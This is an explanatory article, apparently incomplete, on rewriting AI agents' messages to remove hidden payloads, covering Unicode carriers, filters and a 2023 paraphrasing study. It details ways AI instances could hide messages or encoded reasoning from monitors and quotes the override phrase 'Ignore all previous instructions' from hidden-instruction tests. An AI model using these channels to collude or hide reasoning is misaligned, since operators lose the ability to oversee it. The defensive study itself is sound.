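# Text Canonicalization and Paraphrasing as Defenses Against Covert Channels Between AI Instances

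## Hidden messages in text and the ways of rewriting it

Text canonicalization and paraphrasing rewrite a message to keep its ordinary content and remove anything hidden in it. These defenses matter when AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence) send each other text. Their operators supervise them largely by reading what they write, which works only if a reader can see everything the text conveys.

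Hidden information in a message is its *payload*. A *covert channel* is any way of passing information that the system's operator did not intend and does not see. One way to create such a channel is *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. People have done this since ancient times, and Herodotus describes a warning sent to the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. The modern study of steganography began with a puzzle known as the prisoners' problem.

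### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, posed a puzzle about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells the puzzle with a warden who will put both prisoners in solitary confinement at the first sign of a cipher, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look harmless. In Simmons's own version, the warden allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forged or altered one, and the prisoners accept the arrangement only if they can check that a letter is genuine.

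The prison scenario was a cover story for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side therefore had to ask how the other's equipment might smuggle out more information than the treaty allowed.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the smallest possible example. A sensor encrypts its report, and the host country can decrypt the report to confirm that it contains the agreed facts and nothing else. Suppose every report has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host finds the text it expected in either form and lets the report pass, but the receiver reads one form as 0 and the other as 1. The report therefore carries a hidden bit, even though its content conceals nothing. The same thing can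 happen in ordinary text wherever two forms count as the same message, because the choice between them can carry extra information.

In Simmons's setting, the host cannot remove hidden messages by re-encrypting every report in one fixed form, because the key it would need would also let it forge reports. An operator of AI agents, by contrast, usually controls the path between them and can rewrite the messages they exchange, at least as long as nobody needs the exact original.

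### Wardens that read and wardens that rewrite

A *passive warden* only reads messages. In network security, *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) gives statistical analysis of traffic as a typical passive technique. An *active warden* also changes the messages it delivers, whether or not they look suspicious.

Wartime postal censors were active wardens. According to Hopper, Langford and von Ahn in *Provably Secure Steganography*, they sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random to stop any secrets that might be there. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a censor who instead paraphrased a telegram, changing "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had evidently replaced a word that mattered to the recipient.

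Hopper and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to rewrite text instead of only looking for hidden messages and stopping the ones found. They described the passive warden's task as a game in which the warden may study as much ordinary communication as it likes, then receives either ordinary text or text with a payload and has to guess which. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it guesses "payload" when there is one and when there isn't. They proved that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, as is standard to assume in cryptography, some schemes keep this advantage negligible for every warden with realistic computing power. They also proved that hidden messages can survive an active warden whose power to alter the text is limited.

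Both results assume that the sender can draw on a perfect source of ordinary text at will, and Hopper and colleagues call this source the weakest point of their constructions. A language model comes closer to meeting this assumption than a human letter-writer does, because it produces ordinary text on request. So a warden cannot count on detecting hidden messages, and a few small edits may not be enough to block them.

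*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) applies the prisoners' problem to AI agents. Its passive monitor reads every channel, and a stronger version also sees the agents' internal states. Its active monitor can also insert its own messages. The paper also explains why agents might collude without anything like a wish to deceive. Suppose that agents do better at their assigned goal by colluding and lose reward only when they are caught. Hidden collusion then earns more reward than honest work, which forgoes the gain, or open collusion, which is penalized. Training that rewards results could therefore push agents toward hidden collusion.

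The prisoners had to agree on a code before they went to their cells. Motwani and colleagues point out that agents with enough common knowledge may be able to settle on one without communicating first. Two instances of the same model have a great deal in common because their trained parameters are identical.

Dimgba and Williams (2026) use this arrangement in *STEGOGUARD-LM* but replace the warden with a rewriting stage. A sender hides a payload in its answer to a visible prompt, the defense processes the answer, and a receiver tries to extract the payload. The receiver knows how to decode the payload, but the defender sees only the prompt and the answer. Whether the defense works depends on where in the text the payload is hidden.

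### One message in three layers

Take a short report from one agent to another:

> The backup finished at 02:40. Two files failed, so I'll retry them at noon.

The lowest layer is the *characters*. A computer stores text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The apostrophe in "I'll" may be the straight one, U+0027, or the curved one, U+2019. Any of the spaces may be the ordinary U+0020 or the no-break space U+00A0, which usually looks the same on a screen. Some code points are invisible. A person reading the report will probably notice none of these differences, but a receiving program can detect all of them.

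The *wording* is the level above the characters. "Finished" could be "completed" or "ended", "noon" could be "midday", and the failed files could be mentioned before the time of the backup. Someone comparing two versions would see that they differ but have no reason to care.

An agent can also hide information in the *meaning* of a message. An honest agent cannot vary 02:40 or the number of failed files, because those are facts, but it does choose when to retry, and eleven o'clock or three might have worked as well as noon. It also chooses whether to retry at all or ask first, and whether to mention the failures. Changing any of these choices changes the meaning of the message, so a warden that moved the retry from noon to one o'clock would give the receiver a false report.

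The layers overlap. Bullet points and capital letters belong somewhere between characters and wording, and rewording "noon" as "around midday" also makes the meaning a little vaguer.

### Three kinds of rewriting

*Canonicalization* uses rules to replace all forms that count as equivalent with one fixed form. One rule might turn every apostrophe into the straight one, and another might turn every kind of blank into a single ordinary space. Such a rule gives the same output for any two equivalent inputs, and applying it a second time changes nothing, so anyone can check the output by running the rule again. Canonicalization only replaces forms that someone has listed as equivalent, so it leaves "finished" and "completed" unchanged unless the list pairs them.

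*Re-encoding* moves the content into another language or format. A warden could translate the report into German, and perhaps back again. It could also fill in a fixed record, such as `backup_end=02:40; failed=2; retry=12:00`. The record has no slot for a verb, so it removes the choice between "finished" and "completed", whereas a German translation may well use a different expression for each. How much a re-encoding removes therefore depends on how much freedom the target format allows.

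*Paraphrasing* uses a model, the paraphraser, to put the message in other words while keeping its meaning. The report might come out as "The backup ended at 2:40 a.m. Two files did not go through; I'm trying them again at midday." Paraphrasing can remove differences that no rule covers. Unlike rules, however, it doesn't guarantee that two equivalent versions of a message will come out identical, because the paraphraser may keep the sentence order or an unusual word. Still, in a 2023 test, Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing can severely restrict hidden communication.

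### Bits, entropy and capacity

Comparing these operations requires a unit of measurement. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Shannon measured a choice among equally likely options by the logarithm of their number. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A choice among eight options carries 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and one of a teletype's 32 symbols carries 5. When choices are independent, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add.

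Suppose the sender of the backup report can choose among two apostrophe characters, four verbs and eight hours for the retry. That makes 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 different messages, or 6 bits. The table shows what happens to those bits under an exact rule for apostrophes and then under an ideal paraphraser, which always chooses the same verb.

| State of the message | Apostrophe | Verb | Hour of retry | Total |
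|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sent | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| After canonicalization of characters | 0 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| After an ideal paraphrase as well | 0 | 0 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Real options are seldom equally likely. Shannon's general measure is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about which option will occur:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. Four equally likely verbs have an entropy of 2 bits. If the agent normally writes "finished" 70% of the time and each of the other three verbs 10% of the time, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. This matters for a sender that wants to get past a passive warden too. Using all four verbs equally often would stand out in the statistics, so the sender has to keep to the usual frequencies and has less room.

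*Semantic entropy* is the uncertainty about the meaning of what a model will say, regardless of wording. In the table, it is the 3 bits in the hour of the retry. Motwani and colleagues consider paraphrasing an insufficient defense partly because it preserves semantic entropy, and a later proof makes this limit precise.

Shannon also estimated that the structure of English fixes roughly half of what people write and that they choose the other half, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows at most 4.75 bits per character, so half of that is about 2,400 bits in a text of 1,000 characters. This is a very generous upper limit on a hidden payload, because longer patterns lower it and because it includes the information that conveys the text's own content.

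*Capacity* is the most information that a channel can carry reliably, per message or per unit of text. What remains after the warden has rewritten the message is the *residual capacity*. Take a channel in which each payload bit is a choice between two synonyms, and a rewriter that swaps each synonym for the other with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Its residual capacity per choice is

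$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If the rewriter changes each word with probability $p$ of one half, the resulting words are random and the capacity is zero. With $p$ at 0.1, the capacity is about 0.53 bits. With $p$ at 1, the rewriter changes every word and the capacity returns to a full bit, because the receiver can reverse the code. More generally, Shannon proved that when a device with finite memory turns one stream of symbols into another, the output has at most the entropy of the input, and exactly as much if a second device could undo the change. The number of words a paraphraser alters is therefore a poor guide to how much hidden information it removes. To remove that information, it has to merge different inputs into the same output, or add enough randomness that the receiver cannot tell them apart.

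The case of $p$ = 0.1 also shows that a common test, *exact recovery*, can mislead. It checks whether the receiver gets every bit of the payload right. With 100 synonym choices and no protection against errors, all of them come through unchanged about once in 38,000 attempts, so the defense would appear almost completely successful on this test. But the residual capacity is still 53 bits, which a sender can use by adding redundancy. Anderson and Petitcolas name error-correcting codes and plain repetition as ways of surviving a warden's changes. Motwani and colleagues accordingly count a hidden channel as working if what the receiver decodes gives it any information about the payload.

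### The precedent in network security

Engineers built wardens that rewrite network traffic long before anyone needed them for language models. Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet begins with a header, a row of fields for information such as addresses and lengths. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, described a *traffic normalizer* that rewrites packets in transit. They were worried about ambiguity rather than steganography. An attacker could send packets that a security monitor would interpret one way and the target computer another, so the normalizer removed the ambiguity before the monitor saw the traffic. They went through the header field by field to find what needed fixing. Their program could process 100,000 packets per second in memory.

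More normalization gives more protection, but according to *Network Intrusion Detection*, it also requires the normalizer to store more information about past traffic, slows everything down, and interferes more with the messages the two ends mean to exchange.

In 2002 Fisk and colleagues used the same approach against hidden information. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* presents an active warden inside a network firewall. Such wardens had been mostly an idea for nearly two decades. For example, the header of TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, has a 16-bit field that points to urgent data and a one-bit flag that tells the receiving computer whether to look at that field. When the flag is off, the field has no meaning, so a sender could hide any 16 bits there. A warden can remove them without affecting legitimate traffic by setting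 the field to zero whenever the flag is off.

Fisk and colleagues called the standard behind this *minimal requisite fidelity*. A warden may degrade a signal to the lowest level that its legitimate users still accept. The aim is to destroy the payload. A short account of the project by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) describes all traffic passing through such wardens, which disturb each carrier to that level. Degrading a signal this far does not always destroy the payload. It works for the unused urgent field, but not for the destination address, which is something like a layer of meaning in the packet. A sender can signal by choosing which of several computers to contact, and a warden that changed the address would send the packet to the wrong place.

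Another weakness of fixed rules is that the other side can learn them. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* addresses covert channels that adapt to evade a known filter, and Dimgba and Williams describe attempts to counter them with wardens that vary their rules over time. They are cautious about applying those results to language, where a varying rewriter must also preserve the meaning of legitimate messages.

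### Why prose is harder than packets

Fisk and colleagues could offer high assurance for what they call structured carriers, which have an objective specification. The specification defines the fields and which values matter, so the warden can overwrite the rest. For unstructured carriers such as images, the warden is limited to changes that people won't perceive, a limit that is vaguer but still measurable. Anderson and Petitcolas attacked hidden marks in audio by randomly deleting some sound samples and duplicating others. They could do this to one sample in 8,000 of a pure tone, or one in 500 of classical music, before they or their colleagues heard a difference.

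A warden rewriting prose has neither a specification nor a budget of that kind. No document states which differences between words matter, and readers perceive every word, so perception sets no useful threshold. "Noon" and "midday" are equivalent to most people, but not to a script that searches the agents' messages for the word "noon". "Two files failed" and "a couple of files failed" may be equally good in conversation, but an agent that has to check whether both files are back needs the exact number. "I'll retry them" is a commitment in a way that "I plan to retry them" is not. In program code, names and quotations, the exact form is often what matters.

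What counts as the same message therefore depends on who reads it and for what purpose, and a paraphraser can only estimate this. Changing too little leaves distinctions that can carry a payload, while changing too much damages the work. Motwani and colleagues list lower task performance among the frequent drawbacks of paraphrasing. Characters are the exception among the three layers, because the Unicode standard defines which sequences of code points are equivalent.

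## Invisible and look-alike characters: what Unicode normalization removes

Unicode has a code point for nearly every written character in use, and for many characters with no visible shape. Most of the invisible ones help with layout, for instance by controlling where a line may break or whether two letters join. In English text they usually have no effect, so a sender can add them without changing what a person sees.

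Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* includes a sample file that a browser displays as two square brackets with nothing between them. A script that lists the file's code points finds twelve more characters inside the brackets, which spell "Language Log". On some readers' computers, the browser misread the file's encoding and displayed gibberish, which at least showed that something was there.

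### The carriers and how much each can hold

Those twelve are *tag characters*, from the Unicode block that runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F. Each corresponds to one character in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation, so a hidden text needs as many tags as it has characters. *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode standard, explains that the Unicode Consortium intended them to label the language of a passage, deprecated them when that proved complicated and unnecessary, and later reused them in emoji.

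*Zero-width characters* are less compact. The zero width space, U+200B, marks places where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The zero width non-joiner and joiner, U+200C and U+200D, keep neighboring letters apart or connect them. A sender that uses only two of these characters encodes one bit with each. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) used 96 of them to hide the 12-character text "Reply VIOLET", eight for each character.

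A *variation selector* follows a character and selects a particular version of it, such as the colored emoji instead of the plain symbol. Unicode has 256 of them, so each can carry one byte. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of the character-selector pairs that have an effect. After any other character, including an English letter, a selector changes nothing on the screen.

*Look-alike letters* are visible but easy to mistake for one another. The Cyrillic а, U+0430, looks like the Latin a. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives "scope" as a word that can be imitated entirely in Cyrillic letters. Each of its five letters can be Latin or Cyrillic, so the word has 32 forms and can carry 5 bits. *Unusual spaces*, such as the no-break space, can replace ordinary ones, so each gap between words can also carry a bit.

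The length of the visible text limits how much a sender can hide with look-alikes and spaces, but a sender can add as many invisible characters as the delivery system accepts. These characters are hidden only from people. The Language Log file contains 51 bytes but displays two characters, and any program can detect that mismatch.

### What the normal forms merge

*Unicode normalization* exists because Unicode often has several ways to encode the same character. The letter Å may be the single character U+00C5, an A followed by a combining ring, or the old sign for the ångström unit, U+212B. A program that compares code points would treat these as three different texts. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normal forms that remove such differences.

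The forms use two kinds of equivalence. *Canonically equivalent* sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave the same, like the three versions of Å. *Compatibility equivalence* is looser and includes pairs that may look different. For example, the ligature ﬁ is compatibility equivalent to the letters f and i, the superscript ⁵ to an ordinary 5, and the no-break space to an ordinary space.

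To normalize a text, software first splits its characters into their parts. It then sorts combining marks into a fixed order, so a q with a dot above and a dot below comes out the same whichever dot came first. NFD stops there. NFC then puts the parts back together where Unicode has a combined character, so every encoding of Å becomes U+00C5. NFKD and NFKC (the K stands for compatibility) work like NFD and NFC but also replace compatibility equivalents.

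Canonically equivalent texts always have the same NFC form, so a warden who normalizes a message removes any information hidden in the choice among them. For example, the choice among three versions of Å can carry up to 1.58 bits before normalization and none afterwards.

That scope leaves out most of the carriers. Zero-width characters and tags have no equivalents, so all four forms leave them in place. Variation selectors also survive, because the Unicode Consortium requires them to be stable under normalization. It uses them to preserve distinctions that normalization would otherwise erase, including the special forms of 1,002 Chinese characters. Look-alikes from different alphabets remain too, since a Cyrillic а is a different letter from a Latin a.

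### Filters that go further

Deleting every character in the Unicode category Cf ("format") removes zero-width characters and tags, but misses variation selectors, which Unicode classes as nonspacing marks (category Mn). Deleting all of Mn as well would strip the accents from any text that stores them separately from their letters. The Cf filter also removes some visible characters, such as the Arabic year sign.

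A better criterion is the property *Default_Ignorable_Code_Point*, which marks characters that software should normally leave invisible if it doesn't support them. It covers zero-width characters, tags and variation selectors. The mapping *NFKC_Casefold* applies NFKC, removes differences between uppercase and lowercase letters, and deletes every character with this property.

Look-alike letters need another tool, the *skeleton* from *Unicode Security Mechanisms*. In left-to-right text without Hebrew or Arabic characters, software computes it in four steps:

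1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group, according to a published file.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The standard counts two strings as confusable if they have the same skeleton. For text that runs in both directions, the software first puts the characters in the order a reader would see them.

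The table compares the effect of each operation on the carriers.

| Carrier | NFC or NFD | NFKC or NFKD | NFKC_Casefold | Deleting category Cf | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | stay | stay | removed | removed | removed |
| Tag characters | stay | stay | removed | removed | removed |
| Variation selectors | stay | stay | removed | stay | removed |
| No-break space | stays | becomes a space | becomes a space | stays | becomes a space |
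| Cyrillic а for Latin a | stays | stays | stays | stays | merged |

Only the skeleton handles all five carriers, but a warden cannot deliver it in place of the message because it merges characters that look alike. For example, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase l, so "A1" turns into "Al". The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes because they are meant for comparing strings, not for display.

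The look-alike file also conflicts with normalization in places. It maps about 6,565 characters, 31 of them to a different target than NFKC does, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One is the long s (ſ), which NFKC maps to s and the file maps to f. A warden can still use the file selectively, for instance to replace a Cyrillic letter inside an otherwise Latin word.

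### Why order and repetition matter

When a filter deletes a character, the characters on either side become adjacent and may combine. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives an example in Java, which stores text in 16-bit units. Higher code points don't fit in one unit, so Java represents each of them with two, a high surrogate followed by a low surrogate. An unpaired surrogate doesn't represent any character.

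AWS tested a filter, commonly recommended online, that deletes tag characters in a single pass. The test string consisted of four surrogates in the order high, high, low, low. Java reads the middle two as a tag character and the outer two as unpaired surrogates. When the filter deletes the tag character, the outer two become adjacent, and Java reads them as a new tag character, which remains in the output.

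The corrected version also deletes stray surrogates and repeats the pass until the text stops changing. Either measure alone would have dealt with this string. AWS removes stray surrogates partly because many models can recombine adjacent ones on their own. Python doesn't combine surrogates, so the problem doesn't arise there in the same form and one pass is enough.

An error in the online filter's range check also lets through U+E007F, the last character of the tag block. AWS's correction checks for surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes some legitimate characters, including a range of rare Chinese ones.

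The order of normalization and deletion also matters. The *combining grapheme joiner*, U+034F, is an invisible character that stops normalization from sorting the marks on either side of it. It is meant for texts such as pointed Hebrew, where the order of certain marks can matter. If a warden normalizes a message and then deletes the joiner, the marks stay in the order the sender chose, which can carry a bit. The warden therefore has to normalize after its last deletion, as the skeleton procedure does in its fourth step.

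The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalized strings can also produce text that is not normalized, for example when the second begins with an accent that belongs on the last letter of the first. If a platform delivers an agent's output in pieces, it therefore has to normalize the assembled message as well as check each piece. A warden can confirm that its procedure has finished by running the whole procedure again on the output and checking that nothing changes.

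### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A *deny-list* specifies which characters to remove and leaves the rest. Graves recommends a narrow one that targets the code point patterns of known encodings, to spare legitimate uses. This makes sense against an outsider who copies a published trick, but two cooperating instances could switch to any invisible character that the list omits.

A sender has many invisible characters to choose from. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) describes a way to mark texts with invisible characters so that writers can show that someone trained a model on them. Li, Eichler and colleagues tested the 235 code points in the Control and Format categories and found 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. A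 sender could use more than these 130, because variation selectors belong to a category they did not test.

They then checked how many of the 130 survived ordinary handling. All of them survived in posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, although some appeared in escaped form in the page source. Five of six reconstructed procedures for cleaning training data removed none. The sixth, from a dataset called the Pile, removed seven. At most 20 survived in PDF files, depending on the font and the viewer.

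Li and colleagues also asked three chatbots to repeat text containing the characters. DeepSeek and Le Chat reproduced all 130 when they received them as direct input. ChatGPT reproduced 32, which suggests a filter. An alphabet of 32 characters still carries 5 bits per character, only about 2 bits fewer than the full set, so a deny-list that removes three quarters of the invisible characters can leave most of the capacity per character.

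An *allow-list* blocks every character that isn't on it. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* has one for identifiers such as domain names. It excludes default-ignorable characters, characters that NFKC would change, and code points with no assigned character. It also excludes Unicode's 137,468 private-use characters, whose meaning the Consortium leaves to agreement among their users. No normal form alters these private-use characters.

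Prose needs characters that the identifier list leaves out, such as spaces and punctuation. For agents that work only in English, the allow-list could be the 95 printable ASCII characters, the line break and any symbols the task requires. That list would block even invisible characters that nobody had thought of, including any added in future versions of Unicode. An allow-list that covers several alphabets still admits look-alikes. A check for mixed alphabets catches "paypal" with a single Cyrillic letter in it, but misses "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

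The warden also has to decide what to do with a character that is not on the list. The Unicode Consortium advises against simply deleting *noncharacters*, 66 code points reserved for programs' internal use, for security reasons, and suggests replacing them with a visible character, U+FFFD. That is sensible for ordinary software, but the replacements would show a receiver where the sender had put something, and those positions could carry a payload. A warden concerned with covert channels does better to delete the character, recheck the result, and log the original text for the operator.

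### What the rules cost legitimate text

Removing invisible characters does almost no harm to plain English. NFKC can damage even plain English, because it removes formatting that carries meaning. For example, 2⁵ becomes 25, and 1¼ hours becomes 11⁄4 hours, which looks like eleven quarters. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFC with a separate rule for spaces avoids these errors.

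NFKC_Casefold has the same problem and also removes capitals, so it turns "US" into "us" and can break passwords and file names. Programs use it to compare strings. A warden can delete default-ignorable characters, as NFKC_Casefold does, without making its other changes.

Deleting invisible characters breaks some emoji, though this hardly matters in messages between software agents. AWS notes that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by tag characters for the region, so removing the tags leaves three identical black flags. Many emoji of families or professions use zero width joiners and would split into separate pictures without them.

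Losses in other languages are more serious. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "names" without a zero width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" needs a zero width joiner, and readers find it unacceptable without one.

The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends allowing joiners only in certain contexts, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. There, a joiner usually changes how the text looks, so it is no longer hidden. The rule works less well for Tamil, which needs a joiner in one specific case. Most of the Tamil sequences that the general rule permits look the same with or without the joiner, so an operator whose agents write Tamil would need a stricter rule for that script.

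A broad Cf filter can change what a text means. Cf includes the Unicode characters that separate a passage from an annotation on it, and removing them runs the annotation into the main text. According to *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the result may be unreadable or have the opposite meaning. A filter can avoid this by removing the annotation together with its markers, or by keeping both.

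### How well models read invisible text

An invisible payload is useful only if the receiver can read it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (March 2026), Graves tested whether models could, using 30 trivia questions. Each contained an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer, so the reply showed which text the model had followed. Some runs encoded the instruction in zero-width characters and others in tag characters.

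Graves tested the models under four conditions: no hint, a hint about which code points to look for, the complete decoding rules, and the complete rules with hidden text that began with "Ignore all previous instructions". Graves ran each condition with and without a tool for executing Python code, collecting 8,308 responses from five models. The table shows the share of each model's responses that followed the hidden instruction, with both encodings and all hint levels combined.

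| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The averages combine conditions with very different results. With neither hint nor tool, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, rates ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 reached 100% on instructions encoded in tag characters. GPT-5.2 reached about 70% on zero-width characters but almost never followed instructions in tag characters. Graves suspects that the difference comes from the models' training data or from their tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes.

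The relevant figures depend on the threat. Someone who plants invisible instructions in a web page usually can't tell the model how to decode them, so the low rates without hints apply. Two instances that already share a code are closer to the condition with full rules, so the high rates apply to covert channels.

The test also measured whether a model obeyed the instruction, so a model that decoded it and ignored it counted the same as one that never noticed it. Willingness to obey clearly affected the results, since the "ignore all previous instructions" wording lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 32.0% to 23.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 43.7% to 59.6%. Because the rates are only a lower bound on what these five models could decode, and newer models have since overtaken all five, an operator can't safely assume that a receiver will be unable to read the characters.

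Graves considers filtering in the tokenizer the most robust defense, because the model never receives the hidden text. But an agent with a code tool can bypass the tokenizer by saving a message to a file and having a script read the original characters. A filter on the path between the agents covers both cases, because it acts before the message reaches either the model or the script.

Rewriting by a model can remove invisible characters without such a filter. Li and colleagues tested 2,000 marked documents against several kinds of editing. Replacing half the words with synonyms left 99.9% of the marks detectable, because the invisible characters between the words stayed in place. No marks were detectable after paraphrasing, or after translation into another language and back. Both methods generate new text from the meaning of the original, and the invisible characters contribute nothing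 to that meaning.

That result concerns whole marks, so it doesn't prove that every individual character disappeared. A paraphraser may also copy code, names or quotations unchanged, including any invisible characters in them. It could even follow instructions in the hidden text. AWS describes this risk for an assistant that reads an email containing an invisible instruction to delete the user's inbox. Character rules take so little compute that they can run both before and after paraphrasing.

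### What character rules leave behind

Every normal form leaves ASCII text unchanged, so a choice between two ASCII versions of a sentence survives all of them. An agent can write 1,000 or 1000, "color" or "colour", and 02:40 or 2:40. It can put one or two spaces after a period, and it can include or omit many commas, such as the one after an opening "At noon". The choice between a straight and a curved apostrophe also survives, because Unicode does not treat the two as equivalent, so a warden needs a separate rule to merge them.

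These choices can carry far less data than invisible characters. A short report with five optional commas, four numbers with two possible formats each and three words with two possible spellings offers 12 bits, while the invisible version of "Reply VIOLET" used 96. Other channels are harder tests of rewriting because rules deal with invisible characters so thoroughly. Dimgba and Williams include a Unicode condition in *STEGOGUARD-LM* only as a control.

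More rules can reduce the remainder. Collapsing repeated spaces is easy in prose, though it would break Python code, where indentation matters. A dictionary can unify spelling as long as it spares names and quotations. Numbers are harder because the comma in "1,000" groups digits in English, marks a decimal fraction in German, and separates two values in some data files. A rule for commas would also have to account for the meaning of the sentence. "We told the testers, Ann and Raj" probably means that Ann and Raj are the testers, but adding a comma after "Ann" makes it more likely that they are two other people.

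Agents that exchange token numbers instead of text can also choose how to divide the text. A language model works with *tokens*, pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The same text can often be divided in more than one way. For example, "backup" might be one token, or "back" followed by "up". A six-letter word has five places to cut, so it can be divided in up to 32 ways, enough to encode 5 bits, if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. Every division converts back to the same text, so inspecting the text would not reveal which one was used.

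To close this channel, the warden converts the token numbers to text, applies its character rules, and converts the result back with the standard tokenizer, which always splits a given text the same way. The words stay as they were, but the sender can no longer hide information in how they are split. The warden has to do this for every message, because a token sequence's appearance does not reliably show whether it hides anything. If the agents exchange only text, the channel does not exist because the tokens have already been converted.

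## The 2023 measurement of paraphrasing: three bits per kilobyte

Character rules don't change word choice, so a warden needs a model to disrupt information hidden there. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023), working at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured how much hidden information survives when a model rewrites the text. They found that under the right conditions, no more than about 3 bits survive per kilobyte.

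Roger and Greenblatt were mainly worried about a single model hiding things from the people who read its work. Language models often do better on hard problems when they first write out their intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, and a supervisor can check those steps for signs of trouble. In *encoded reasoning*, the model hides some of the steps in its phrasing and reads them back later in the same text. The sender and receiver are the same model at two points in a document, but a warden who rewrites the text in between has the same job as one who stands between two agents. They note that the same skill would let separate instances communicate.

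To show that encoded reasoning can improve performance, the researchers trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. Each question included a short biography from which the model could infer the user's leaning, but only in several steps. Models that answered directly matched the user 54% of the time. Models that first encoded an intermediate result by choosing one of 18 harmless opening sentences matched 80% of the time. Randomly chosen opening sentences gave no improvement, so the gain came from the encoded information rather than the extra text. However, two of the six training runs failed to learn the code reliably.

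Nobody had seen models hide information in their reasoning unprompted. Earlier experiments had found that models' results on math and logic problems hardly depended on how they phrased their reasoning, and Roger and Greenblatt concluded that models were probably not hiding anything in it. Since the researchers had no natural examples to study, they built their own hidden channels and tested paraphrasing against those.

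### The four-step test

Each trial starts with a question and a random string of bits, and goes through four steps:

1. The sender answers the question and hides the bits in its answer.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. The receiver, which knows the question and the hiding scheme, tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

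Because the bits are random, the receiver can't infer them from the question, so any accuracy above chance must come from the text. The scoring prevents a paraphraser from winning by deleting everything and a sender from winning by writing only the payload.

Roger and Greenblatt tried six schemes. Two came from *watermarking*, which marks a model's output so that someone can later recognize it. These two need the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, so Roger and Greenblatt ran them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose parameters anyone can download. The other four were instructions in the prompt of GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. One of these had a payload of 4 bits, one of 6 bits and two of 30 bits.

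The questions were 256 varied instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 multiple-choice math questions from AQUA-RAT. Many of the AlpacaEval instructions are open-ended, which gives a sender plenty of room to hide information. Answers to the math questions are more predictable, and a paraphraser can do well by carrying over a few key steps. The score was the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer from another model. For the math questions, Roger and Greenblatt scored how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct, since any paraphraser can copy a final answer.

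### Plain and context-aware paraphrasing

GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers under two sets of instructions. The *plain* paraphraser received only the answer and had to change its format and phrasing while keeping all the information. The *context-aware* paraphraser also received the question and had to keep only the information relevant to answering it.

The difference between plain and context-aware paraphrasing matters when a sender adds something unnecessary. If the backup report from the first section ended with a remark about the weather, a plain paraphraser would reword the remark, while a context-aware one should drop it. Neither would change the hour of the retry, which is relevant whether or not it also carries a payload.

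Giving the paraphraser still more information can make it more effective. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) describes payloads hidden in a model's manner of reasoning. Telling the paraphraser which habit carried the payload raised the error rate of the hidden bits about tenfold, though the test covered only one habit and one set of questions. In practice, a warden will usually know what a message is for, but not how a sender might be hiding data in it.

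### Why use a weaker model?

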